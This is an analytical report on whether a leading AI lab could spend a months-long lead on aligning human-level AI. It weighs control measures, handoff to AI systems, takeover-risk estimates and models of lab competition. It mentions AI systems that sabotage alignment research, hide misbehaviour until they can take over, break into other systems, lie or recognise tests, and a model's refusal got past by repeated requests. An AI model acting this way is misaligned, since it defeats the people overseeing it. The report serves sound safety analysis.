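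Extra weeks also let a lab correct more failures. Suppose a lab follows Anthropic's plan and retrains until a model passes its audits, with each round taking two weeks. As in the earlier example, one attempt in ten produces an aligned model, and three tests together miss 2.7% of misaligned ones. About 12% of attempts will then pass. A one-month pause gives the lab time for two rounds and a 23% chance of getting a model that passes. A three-month pause gives it six rounds and a 55% chance. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the chances are 76% after one month and 99% after three. With these invented numbers, the two extra months raise the chance of a pass by more when alignment is harder.

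AI systems that do research faster than people could shorten each round of research, but misaligned ones might sabotage it. Labs can reduce this danger with control measures, which limit the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned. For example, labs can restrict the system's access to computers, have other models monitor it, and give it tasks whose results people can check.

However, checking takes human time. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the main limit on progress during the pause. More capable systems would then bring little benefit, because the lab would have to hold back their work until its staff understood it.

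### Evidence of danger

The copies may find that alignment is much harder than the lab hoped. Karnofsky thought a lead would still be valuable, because the lab could use it to produce very strong demonstrations of the risk. For example, the lab might catch a seemingly well-behaved system secretly looking for chances to misbehave, and let outside experts repeat the experiment. Governments and other companies that had dismissed the danger might then accept a slowdown.

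Greenblatt and Larsen also want AI systems to work on ways for countries to check each other's compliance with an agreement. If this succeeded, a lead of a few months could bring about a pause of several years. A careful lab would then have improved the outcome without aligning any system more capable than those it already had.

But a company that is ahead has an interest in persuading others to stop, so rivals may distrust its evidence. It could make its warning more credible by stopping first and letting another company overtake it, and could then give its alignment methods to whoever went on to build human-level AI. Greenblatt and Larsen take this option seriously but doubt that any company's chief executive would choose it. They point out that a company's main excuse for continuing, that its rivals would use its methods poorly, might be self-serving.

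### Handing over, or keeping control

If the alignment research goes well, the lab either continues with more capable systems under human control or hands the work over to its AI systems. Greenblatt and Larsen usually recommend handing it over as soon as the systems are aligned and capable enough to do it, because AI systems work much faster than people.

The lab shouldn't spend its whole lead before the handoff, because its AI systems will need time to deal with less careful projects. In the earlier guess of a better than 90% chance of success after a good start, Greenblatt assumed that about a month of the lead remained. On that assumption, a lab with a three-month lead could pause for about two months.

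The handoff is the most disputed part of the plan. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a debate in which Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, disavowed the idea that AI systems should take charge. Boaz Barak also thinks people should keep control. He would use aligned systems to monitor others, and would keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz thinks Barak describes a better trajectory but doesn't know how to reach it, because it requires limiting the rate of progress and nobody has a good way to do that. Mowshowitz also considers a handoff unacceptable, and sees no better plan than not building superintelligence.

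A lab could instead use the time to try to make people more capable. Whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, would let people think at the speed of AI. One guess in the Plan C notes, made with very low confidence, is that it might take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget. That is far longer than any lead the plan assumes.

Greenblatt and Larsen think companies will probably increase capability too quickly and keep people nominally in charge for too long. The handoff would then happen by default as the systems became too fast for anyone to follow, rather than through a deliberate choice among these options.

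### How much research AI can do now

No lab has tried this plan with a fully human-level system, but AI already does much of the routine work of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight.

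OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI cautions that some of the overall improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

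These rates are still too low for unsupervised alignment research. A month-long project might consist of 20 steps of four to eight hours each. An agent that completes 35% of such steps and can't recover from a failure would almost never finish the project alone. With a success rate of 97% per step, it would finish a little over half the time. People often step in after a failure. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI found that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents had completed in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention.

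Agents also struggle to plan experiments and judge research, and work that looks finished can need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). These weaknesses are especially serious in alignment research, where a mistake may go unnoticed until a much more capable system relies on the result.

Still, the trend favours the plan. OpenAI says it has met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It argues that such a system could also do alignment research. But it admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI handles the whole process of building better AI, and that it can't assume alignment will keep pace.

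### Whether a lab would assign its AI to alignment

A lab may have all the AI researchers it needs for this plan and use them for something else. Most of the human researchers at labs now work on capability, and a small minority work on alignment. A lab that thought alignment was the best use of most of its researchers could move them now. Since labs haven't done this, they may well divide their AI researchers in the same way. The next lab will probably be only a few months behind, so the leader can always argue that it has to keep working on capability to stay ahead.

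Defenders of the plan can answer that current models are unlikely to take over, so a lab might reasonably work on capability now and switch to safety when the danger is close. But outsiders can't tell such a lab from one that will never switch. Karnofsky himself warned that, until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten humanity, a lab can nearly always argue for moving fast today so that it can do good later. By the time that argument no longer holds, the lab's managers will have been making it for years.

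A lab might also do enough alignment research without changing how it divides its workforce. Suppose it devotes 5% of its research labour to alignment, and AI then multiplies all its labour by 20. The alignment share now does as much work as the entire lab did before. But capability research has also grown 20-fold, so the lab reaches dangerous systems much sooner. The 5% may be enough if aligning those systems takes a fixed amount of work, but the lab may need a larger share or a pause if each increase in capability makes alignment harder.

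A lab can get the same amount of alignment work by pausing capabilities research or by giving alignment a larger share of its AI workforce. Assigning the whole workforce to alignment for one month provides as much labour as assigning a third of it for three months. But in the second case, the other two-thirds spend those three months making the systems more capable, so the alignment researchers have a harder problem at the end than at the beginning.

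OpenAI's actions in 2026 give some support to both sides. Between January and September, the recorded working weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77%, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Growth was fastest after the company's agents broke into other systems in July. Evidently a lab can move people towards safety when a danger becomes concrete. But a group can grow by 77% and still be a small part of a company.

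On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run Astra because of the model's possible hacking ability. Over the following week, researchers gave Astra-class models 59% less computing power in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed. They gave more to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concluded that computing power naturally shifts to other uses when new controls are introduced. The restriction covered only one model, so this doesn't show what would happen in a general pause. But it suggests that to use its lead, a lab has to decide where the freed computing power goes as well as stop its most dangerous project.

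People close to the labs expect modest sacrifices. Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100, roughly 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its AI research would be, and how much of its lead it would give up for safety. The typical answer was that the company would have a three-month lead and give up one month of it, as Qubit reports in *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). A show of hands is a crude survey, but one month is only half of the two months the company could give up if it kept one for the time after the handoff.

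*AI 2040*'s story of Plan C is also pessimistic. In it, the leading lab pauses reluctantly on the verge of full automation. When competitors catch up, the companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still stay ahead of China, and they resume. *AI 2040* calls this better than Plan D but "still a bad plan". In its view, a few months would be too little time for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

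Governments could require precautions that a lab might not take voluntarily. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested several options for American law, including a rule that labs devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety work that outsiders can inspect. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for mandatory safety rules and urged companies to slow down voluntarily. Such rules would make a careless leader behave more like a careful one, so it would matter less which lab was first.

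Without such a rule, how labs divide their AI workforce could be one of the largest differences between them. If neither lab would assign many AI researchers to alignment, a lead would add little alignment work at either one. But if Lab A would assign 30% and Lab B 3%, a three-month lead would produce ten times as much alignment work at Lab A as at Lab B.

### Whether alignment research would keep up

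Assigning a large share of the AI workforce to alignment helps less if AI is worse at alignment research than at capability research. One reader of Karnofsky's *Playbook* feared that human-level systems, even aligned ones, would speed up capability research much more than research on aligning their successors or people's thinking about how to use such power wisely. Karnofsky agreed that this was a major concern.

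If AI learns best from work that is easy to check, it will probably become good at capability research before alignment research. A researcher who wants a more capable model can often measure success, for instance by how many programming problems the model solves, and a lab can train AI on tasks with clear scores. It is harder to score an argument that a model would behave well if it had a real opportunity to seize power.

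Human checking makes the difference larger. Suppose AI does most research 25 times as fast as people, but people still have to do 4% of capability research and 20% of alignment research at their usual speed. Capability research as a whole then runs about 13 times as fast, and alignment research only about 4 times. In this invented example, a two-month pause produces a little under nine months of alignment research at the old pace, far less than the four years implied by the earlier figure of two years per month.

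OpenAI's staff report something similar, although the evidence is slight. Some pretraining researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model released with the November report, said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who work on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named, and according to Infobae, so did those who work on post-training, the stage after pretraining. Post-training also makes models more capable, so the difference between these groups is not simply one between capability and alignment research. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would remain better at generating ideas for long.

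However, extra AI researchers might help alignment research more than capability research. Capability research often needs very large experiments, so it may run short of computing power before it runs short of researchers, and extra AI researchers would then help it less. Alignment research that consists of reading a model's reasoning, designing tests or looking for flaws in an argument may need less computing power and benefit more from extra labour.

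Whether AI speeds up capability work more than alignment research matters less during a full pause, because alignment research then catches up even if it has sped up only a little. Before and after the pause, the difference matters a great deal, because a slower alignment effort falls further behind every month. So if AI does speed up capability work more, the case for pausing is stronger, but a pause of any given length is less likely to be enough.

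### Estimates of the risk

Several people have estimated how much it would help for a leading lab to spend its lead on alignment. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted scenarios by how much political will there is to reduce the danger. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for a slow, controlled transition, 45% at a company where only a small team is concerned and has limited computing power, and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. In his Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for alignment work and then makes a quick and possibly rough handoff. When *AI 2040* appeared the following July, he put the risk of takeover in its version of Plan C at about 20%.

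Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, compared its plans in the supplement "Comparing Possible Plans". The table gives his median estimates as Hamamoto reports them. Takeoff is the time from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to be the one that happens.

| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of happening |
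|---|---|---|---|
| D: labs race | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| C: leader spends some of its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| C+: domestic rules buy time | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| B: US sabotages Chinese AI projects | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |

Plan C has a 15-point advantage over Plan D, though it lengthens takeoff by only about five weeks. Plan C+ adds nearly five months more and gains only another five points, so safety doesn't increase by a fixed amount with each week of delay. A lab willing to pause would probably also do more safety work before and after the pause, and that extra work may account for a large part of the 15 points.

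Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. His co-authors disagree widely. For the scenario's version of Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover at about 70%, Lifland and co-author Romeo Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. Lifland's 50% is lower than the 60% his supplement implies, but the supplement's Plan C has no domestic regulation, while in the scenario the president promises it.

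Even so, they may agree more about the value of spending a lead than about the overall danger. For Plan D, Greenblatt puts the risk at 45% and Kokotajlo at 90%. Moving from a race to Plan C lowers the risk by about 25 points for Greenblatt and 20 for Kokotajlo, though their estimates of the risk under Plan C are 50 points apart. Lifland's supplement implies a 15-point reduction. These differences are approximate because the definitions of the plans varied slightly between estimates.

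People disagree about both how hard alignment is and how much time it needs. Kokotajlo believes that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the present course won't provide it, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. On that view, a few months would help a little and several years would help a lot. Someone who expects ordinary methods to work nearly as well on human-level AI as they do on today's systems should expect a few months to help more. Christiano puts the chance of takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and easily as they can, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate for a race and much lower than Kokotajlo's.

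All of these figures are judgements, since there is no data on how often civilisations keep control of human-level AI. The people who gave them also worked on the scenario together, so their agreement that Plan C beats Plan D is weaker evidence than if five people had reached that conclusion independently. Most of them have worried about AI takeover for years, which may lead them to overestimate the risk under every plan.

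A plan with a better chance of saving the world may still be the worse choice if it is less likely to be carried out. If we multiply each plan's likelihood by Lifland's estimate of its chance of success, Plan A contributes 2 to 11 percentage points to the total chance of avoiding takeover, and Plan C contributes 4 to 8. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz summarises a similar argument by Alexander, a writer who helped with *AI 2040*. Alexander wants a global pause but expects many of humanity's good outcomes to come without one. He calls nearly every course without a pause "Plan C", including a race, so his Plan C covers more cases than Lifland's. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander too readily accepts that companies should keep building something that might kill everyone.

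None of the estimates compares one named lab with another. Plan C assumes a responsible leader, but a lab with a good reputation may race, and a lab with a poor one may become alarmed and pause. The benefit of having the more attentive lab first depends on how much more likely it is to spend its lead. Suppose Lab A would do so half the time and Lab B one time in ten, a difference of 0.4. With Lifland's figures, having Lab A first lowers the risk of takeover by 0.4 × 15, or six percentage points. With Greenblatt's, it lowers the risk by ten points. If Lab A would spend its lead only one time in five, the benefit falls to 1.5 points with Lifland's figures and 2.5 with Greenblatt's.

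These calculations also assume that the lab is far enough ahead to pause. If Lab A is only a week ahead, it can't pause for a month without letting its rival overtake it.

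## What happens when less careful labs catch up

Suppose Lab A has built a safe human-level system, and a few months later Lab B finishes one that isn't safe. The Influence premise holds only if Lab A's success still makes a takeover less likely after Lab B finishes.

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two ways separate efforts can produce a shared result. He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall on their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's safety depends on whoever builds the lowest wall. He contrasted this with several anti-missile batteries firing at one incoming missile, where everyone's safety depends on the best shot because a single hit is enough.

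The order in which labs build human-level AI doesn't matter in two extreme cases. In the first, any unsafe system can cause a catastrophe, however many safe ones there are. In the second, one safe system can protect everyone from the other labs' failures.

### A model with two labs

The following model is only an illustration. Lab A's system has a 0.73 chance of being safe and Lab B's has a 0.27 chance, as in the row for middling difficulty in the earlier table. If the first system is unsafe, it takes over permanently. If the first is safe and the second isn't, the first has a chance *q* of protecting the world.

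If Lab A is first, a good outcome requires that its system is safe and that either Lab B's system is also safe or the protection works against it. The chance of this is 0.73 × (0.27 + 0.73*q*), where *q* is the chance that the protection works against an unsafe system. If Lab B is first, the chance of a good outcome is 0.27 × (0.73 + 0.27*q*).

Both expressions include 0.73 × 0.27, the chance that both systems are safe, so this term cancels when we subtract one from the other. If *a* = 0.73 and *b* = 0.27 are the two labs' chances of building a safe system, the difference is *a*(1 − *b*)*q* − *b*(1 − *a*)*q* = *q*(*a* − *b*), or 0.46*q*.

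| Chance that protection works (*q*) | Good outcome, Lab A first | Good outcome, Lab B first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 23% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |

When *q* is 0, the world is safe only if both labs succeed, and it makes no difference who tries first. If Lab A goes first, the first attempt is more likely to succeed, but the second, by Lab B, is more likely to fail. The formula at the start of the report doesn't reflect this, because it uses the same chance of the world being safe after a success at either lab.

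We can also relax the assumption that a first failure is final. Let *r* be the chance that a safe second system rescues the world from an unsafe first one. The gain from having Lab A first is then (*q* − *r*)(*a* − *b*). Both *q* and *r* are 0 on Hirshleifer's island and 1 in his missile defence, where the chance of a good outcome is 80% in either order because one success at any time is enough. So the order matters only if a safe system does more good by arriving before an unsafe one than after it. With AI it probably does, because nobody can reverse a completed takeover, and a safe second system can help only if it arrives before the unsafe one has taken over.

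Lab A might also be worse than Lab B at protecting the world, perhaps because it has more scruples about using its power. But only a very large difference would cancel the advantage of Lab A going first. If a first failure is final, Lab B's protection would have to be more than seven times as likely to work as Lab A's. The ratio is this high because Lab B would seldom get to use its protection, which would matter only if its own system turned out safe and Lab A's then failed.

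Extra followers further weaken the case for Lab A. Suppose five labs like Lab B come after it, and protection against each one works or fails independently. With *q* at 0.5, the chance of a good outcome falls from 46% to about 8%, and even with *q* at 0.9 it is only 50%. If the same protection works against all five or none, the chance of a good outcome is about 37% with *q* at 0.5. A leader therefore needs a defence that works against all of its followers, and how soon it needs one depends on how far behind they are.

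### How long leads last

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, and that the longest lead since then, o1's, lasted just over three months. The top-scoring model has changed 17 times since early 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

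The leading companies' scores are often too close for the index to rank them reliably. In Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. Each score has an uncertainty range of ten points or more, so the true order could easily be different.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, tested their skill at attacking computer systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several measurements of the gap in general ability and in particular skills.

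| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One top model and the next | about 7 weeks (median) | The Decoder |
| Closed and open models, October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Closed and open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Closed and open models, cyber skills, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Closed and open models, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
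| American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |

It isn't clear whether open models are catching up. The gap AISI reported in July was smaller than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in cyber skills for models released in 2025. But AISI warned that open models might not soon match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

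All these comparisons use release dates, which can hide part of a lead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held Mythos back between February and June 2026 and had probably given up a good part of "a several-month model lead". Developers can also train their models towards public benchmarks, which makes followers look closer than they are.

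So a careful lab might have about two months to prepare before another leading company has a comparable system, and perhaps half a year before anyone can download one. The second deadline is harder to meet because the lab could negotiate with a handful of companies, but nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

The deadlines also affect who will be first. If the lead changes every couple of months, which of the leading labs reaches human level first may be close to chance. No single test marks when a lab has reached human level, so two or three labs might each have a fair claim to being first.

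### Why followers stay close

Leads are shorter because followers don't have to discover everything for themselves. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream to keep pace with less effort. These labs train on answers from American models (distillation), buy training materials that have become cheaper, and use methods that others have already shown to work, and some also benefit from theft.

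ChinaTalk bases its estimate of this advantage on work by IFP, an American think tank. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese labs, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP calculates that distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about six and a half of those months. The evidence for this is scarce, but the remaining lead is close to the gap Epoch AI observes.

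A lab's lead therefore depends partly on what it lets others see. If distillation is worth six months and American labs hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs have six fewer months of new models to learn from. The gap in what each side has built might then hardly change. A lab can also make copying harder. Anthropic says its early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, though it expects people to find ways around them. Customers also need to see much of what a model does when it works as an agent, and a rival can learn from those actions even if the reasoning is hidden.

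Computing power may also hold followers back less than people assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published figures on its models of a kind that companies usually keep secret. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that labs set common limits on progress using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins.

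Loss is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning made the later models much more capable without improving the network they started from.

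Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. At typical efficiency, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do 10^26 calculations in nine or ten months. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms but still considers computing power important, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

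This could shorten or lengthen leads. A follower that learns the right methods needs fewer chips than people thought, and there are far too many clusters of that size to monitor easily. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this bad news for plans that rely on monitoring large clusters, such as *AI 2040*'s Plan A. But a rival can buy chips more easily than it can obtain a secret method, so a leader with excellent security might keep an advantage in methods for longer than one in hardware. The 10^26 figure also covers only most of the largest models, so some may have used more calculations than that.

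### How fast the leader pulls away

Seven weeks may be a long time if AI is doing the research. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, studied research at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of this to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

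If research runs at twice its old speed, a seven-week lead equals 14 weeks of progress at the old speed. At 25 times the old speed, the fastest in *AI 2040*'s race scenario, it equals more than three years. If Lab B speeds up in the same way when it reaches the same level, it stays seven weeks behind on the calendar but much further behind in capability. Lab A's system would then have a better chance of noticing and stopping an unsafe system, so *q* would rise.

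But many protections can't speed up as much. Hospitals have to install software updates, factories have to make equipment and parliaments have to pass laws. A system that designs a perfect defence in a day gives little protection if the world needs a year to adopt it. Fast progress also leaves Lab A less time to check its successor systems, so *a* may fall while *q* rises.

The acceleration might also depend on hardware that some rivals lack. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies to METR that a company whose researchers become more productive will give them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. When Tadepalli counts this extra computing power, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. The calculation takes the speed of software progress to be proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

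Under this equation, ten times as much research labour makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast if computing power stays the same. A lab with 16 times its rival's computing power and the same labour would also progress about 3.5 times as fast. So a leader could pull away from a rival that is short of chips, but would find it much harder to do so against one with data centres as large as its own. Several companies in the United States have data centres that large.

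### Are most technologies races?

Scott Alexander doubts that being first usually decides much. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written when GPT-4 was current, he argues that developing electricity, cars or computers first made some inventors and founders rich but hardly changed the balance of power between countries. Every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, in that a lab two years behind has slightly worse AI, just as a country that falls behind has slightly worse planes.

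He allows one exception, which is that AI might be able to improve itself without limit once it passed some threshold. A country six months behind could then find overnight that its rival had fusion power and starships. But everyone he knew who expected such a jump also expected disaster. Developers would have no chance to correct a system at one level before it reached the next, and a system that rewrote itself many times in a night would be unlikely to go on doing what they wanted. People who expect a sudden jump therefore have good reason to put alignment first, while those who think AI is a normal technology have little reason to insist on winning.

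His argument fits the model. If progress is gradual, going first gives a lab little extra power to protect anyone, so *q* − *r* is small. If progress jumps suddenly, both labs almost certainly fail, so *a* − *b* is small. In both cases, which lab goes first would make little difference.

However, Alexander was mainly answering people who oppose delay because China might win, and he makes an exception for alignment. If somebody worked out how to align AI, he would want everyone to use the solution, and failing that he would want the people who had it to win. He called this academic at the time because nobody knew how to do it.

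AI could also advance much faster than an ordinary technology without jumping ahead overnight. Lifland estimates that takeoff in a race would last about a year, which would leave time to test and retrain several generations of AI, while a two-month lead could still equal years of ordinary research. Alexander doubted that AI would improve itself quickly because computing power was often the limit, but later reports from Anthropic and METR weaken that reason.

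The stealth bomber comparison also concerns relative power, but safety doesn't depend on that alone. While a slightly worse bomber poses less of a threat, a misaligned AI could still cause a catastrophe despite being slightly less capable, if the world has no good defence against it.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. It determines how quickly a careful lab loses its lead and whether its rivals copy what it does.

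A one-off delay shortens a lab's lead by the length of the delay. On 20 September 2026 a fault in network filters let an unreleased OpenAI model connect to the internet during training. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and resumed training 11 days later. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) reports that the company has acknowledged the pause made it less competitive. Anthropic says it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although it had had no such incident. Six weeks is most of the time that a typical model stays on top. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check the original start date, but Anthropic also disclosed in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, a delay of more than a month.

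Precautions that continuously slow a lab use up its lead more gradually than a pause does. If they make Lab A a fraction *t* slower than Lab B, the gap closes by *t* months every month, and Lab B catches up after (lead ÷ *t*) months. A three-month lead would last 30 months if Lab A were 10% slower and six months if it were 50% slower. By Tadepalli's equation, a lab that moved a fifth of its research computing power to safety work would slow its capability research by only about 10%, if its labour stayed the same. A lab could therefore take substantial ongoing precautions and still keep its lead for some time, but it could not take many long pauses.

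The tax might even be negative. A misaligned system is worth less to customers if they fear it will steal from them or lie, and a government might ban it. A lab that could prove its system safe would then have a commercial advantage. But in 2025 many people kept using o3 and other capable models that sometimes told blatant lies, because the models were so useful. A system waiting for a chance to take over would also behave well in everyday use, so its behavior would give customers no reason to switch.

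Larger pretrained models may be easier to align, which would reduce the alignment tax as well. In Anthropic's recent automated tests, its large Fable 5.2 had a lower misalignment score (2.67) than its small Haiku 5.5 (3.19), according to IT之家. Kaplan warned that more capable models are also better at recognising tests, so part of this difference may not reflect better alignment.

### Whether rivals copy the careful lab

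If the tax is low, Lab A may be able to make Lab B's system safer before Lab B finishes it. This would raise *b* as well as *q*, and it is the least alarming way for a leading lab to influence what happens next.

Amodei calls a version of this the "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but notes that a lab can produce it from second place. He also thinks that Anthropic speeds up its rivals by competing with them, and that the standards it is spreading are still far too low.

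A lab may be less willing to share its safety work when that work is commercially valuable. Many safety publications describe ways of studying models, and a company loses little by sharing them. A method that made products reliably aligned would be worth a lot of money, and publishing it would help competitors. One sceptic of voluntary sharing still estimated a 75% chance that a full, scalable solution to alignment would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe if a lab found and shared it. The sceptic's estimates were 30% for compelling evidence that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI and 20% for a good set of working practices.

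So far, followers have copied abilities more readily than precautions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* makes this point about open models. Distilling the leader's model might pass on some of its good behaviour along with its skills, but it doesn't pass on the monitoring and filters around it. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusal.

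### Attack and defence

If Lab B builds an unsafe system anyway, *q* depends on whether Lab A's system and the rest of the world can contain it. As Mowshowitz describes it, Barak's proposal to keep misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world depends on aligned systems staying ahead of them. But a lead is enough only if defence isn't much harder than attack.

A lead gives software defenders time to use the most capable model to find and repair faults before attackers have an equally good one. For this reason, AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Faults repaired during that time stay repaired after attackers catch up.

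But a fix protects users only after it reaches them, and until then it can help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per release.

Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls that overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

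Defence may be easier in software than in other areas, such as biology. An attacker with a biological weapon would need to succeed only once, while defenders would have to detect the outbreak and then develop, make and distribute a treatment. If a misaligned system could obtain such weapons, *q* might be low even with a year's lead. A safe system would then do the most good by preventing the unsafe one from being built or limiting its access to laboratories and equipment.

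### How a leader could prevent a later disaster

Greenblatt and Larsen's notes for *AI 2040* describe four ways a leading project, once it has handed its work to trustworthy AI systems, might prevent a rival from creating misaligned superintelligence.

The leader could find an alignment method that works for much more capable systems and share it with its competitors. If the method takes few enough resources, they will use it, and the world will have many aligned systems under different owners. If it takes too many, labs that are racing hard will probably ignore it, and their systems are likely to escape control.

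The more careful lab could also try to stay so far ahead that a misaligned rival never becomes strong enough to matter. This works badly if alignment work greatly slows development, since it slows the leader and not the rival. It also requires the leader to keep gaining power very quickly.

A third possibility is regulation. A government could require every lab to use the alignment method even if it is expensive. All labs would then bear the same burden, so the careful lab would no longer fall behind by using the method. A government could also bar competitors from building such systems. Private agreements between companies are legally riskier. Infobae reported that after the heads of several labs called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had agreed to hold back improvements to their products.

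Finally, the leader could interfere with rival projects or take power over them, which Greenblatt and Larsen list as a possibility. A company that did this would be seizing power nobody had given it, and people would have to trust both its leaders and its AI systems. It might also provoke a war. A high *q* is therefore not always good, because this kind of protection could itself become a catastrophe.

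Which of these options is available depends mostly on the alignment tax and the length of the lead. If the tax is low, sharing is possible even with a short lead. If the tax is high and the lead is short, only regulation looks acceptable, and Lab A would have to persuade a government to act within months. Lab A could start making its case before it has a human-level system, and so could a lab that never becomes the first to build one.

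### One lab or several

Whether several labs are safer than one depends on how many of them need to get alignment right. Some people think several are safer because each is another chance to succeed. If five labs each have a 40% chance of success and their results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, but only a 1% chance that all five do. With a single lab, both figures are 40%. Five labs are therefore much better than one if a single success is enough, as in Hirshleifer's missile defence, but much worse if every lab must succeed, as on his island.

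The two-lab model gives an exact condition. Suppose that closing one lab at random is the alternative to keeping both, and that with both open either is equally likely to be first. With only one lab left, the chance of a good outcome is the average of 73% and 27%, or 50%. With two labs, it is higher than 50% only if *q* + *r* is greater than 1. If a safe first system protects the world 60% of the time, a safe second one must be able to rescue it more than 40% of the time. (The calculation assumes that competition doesn't change how careful the labs are.)

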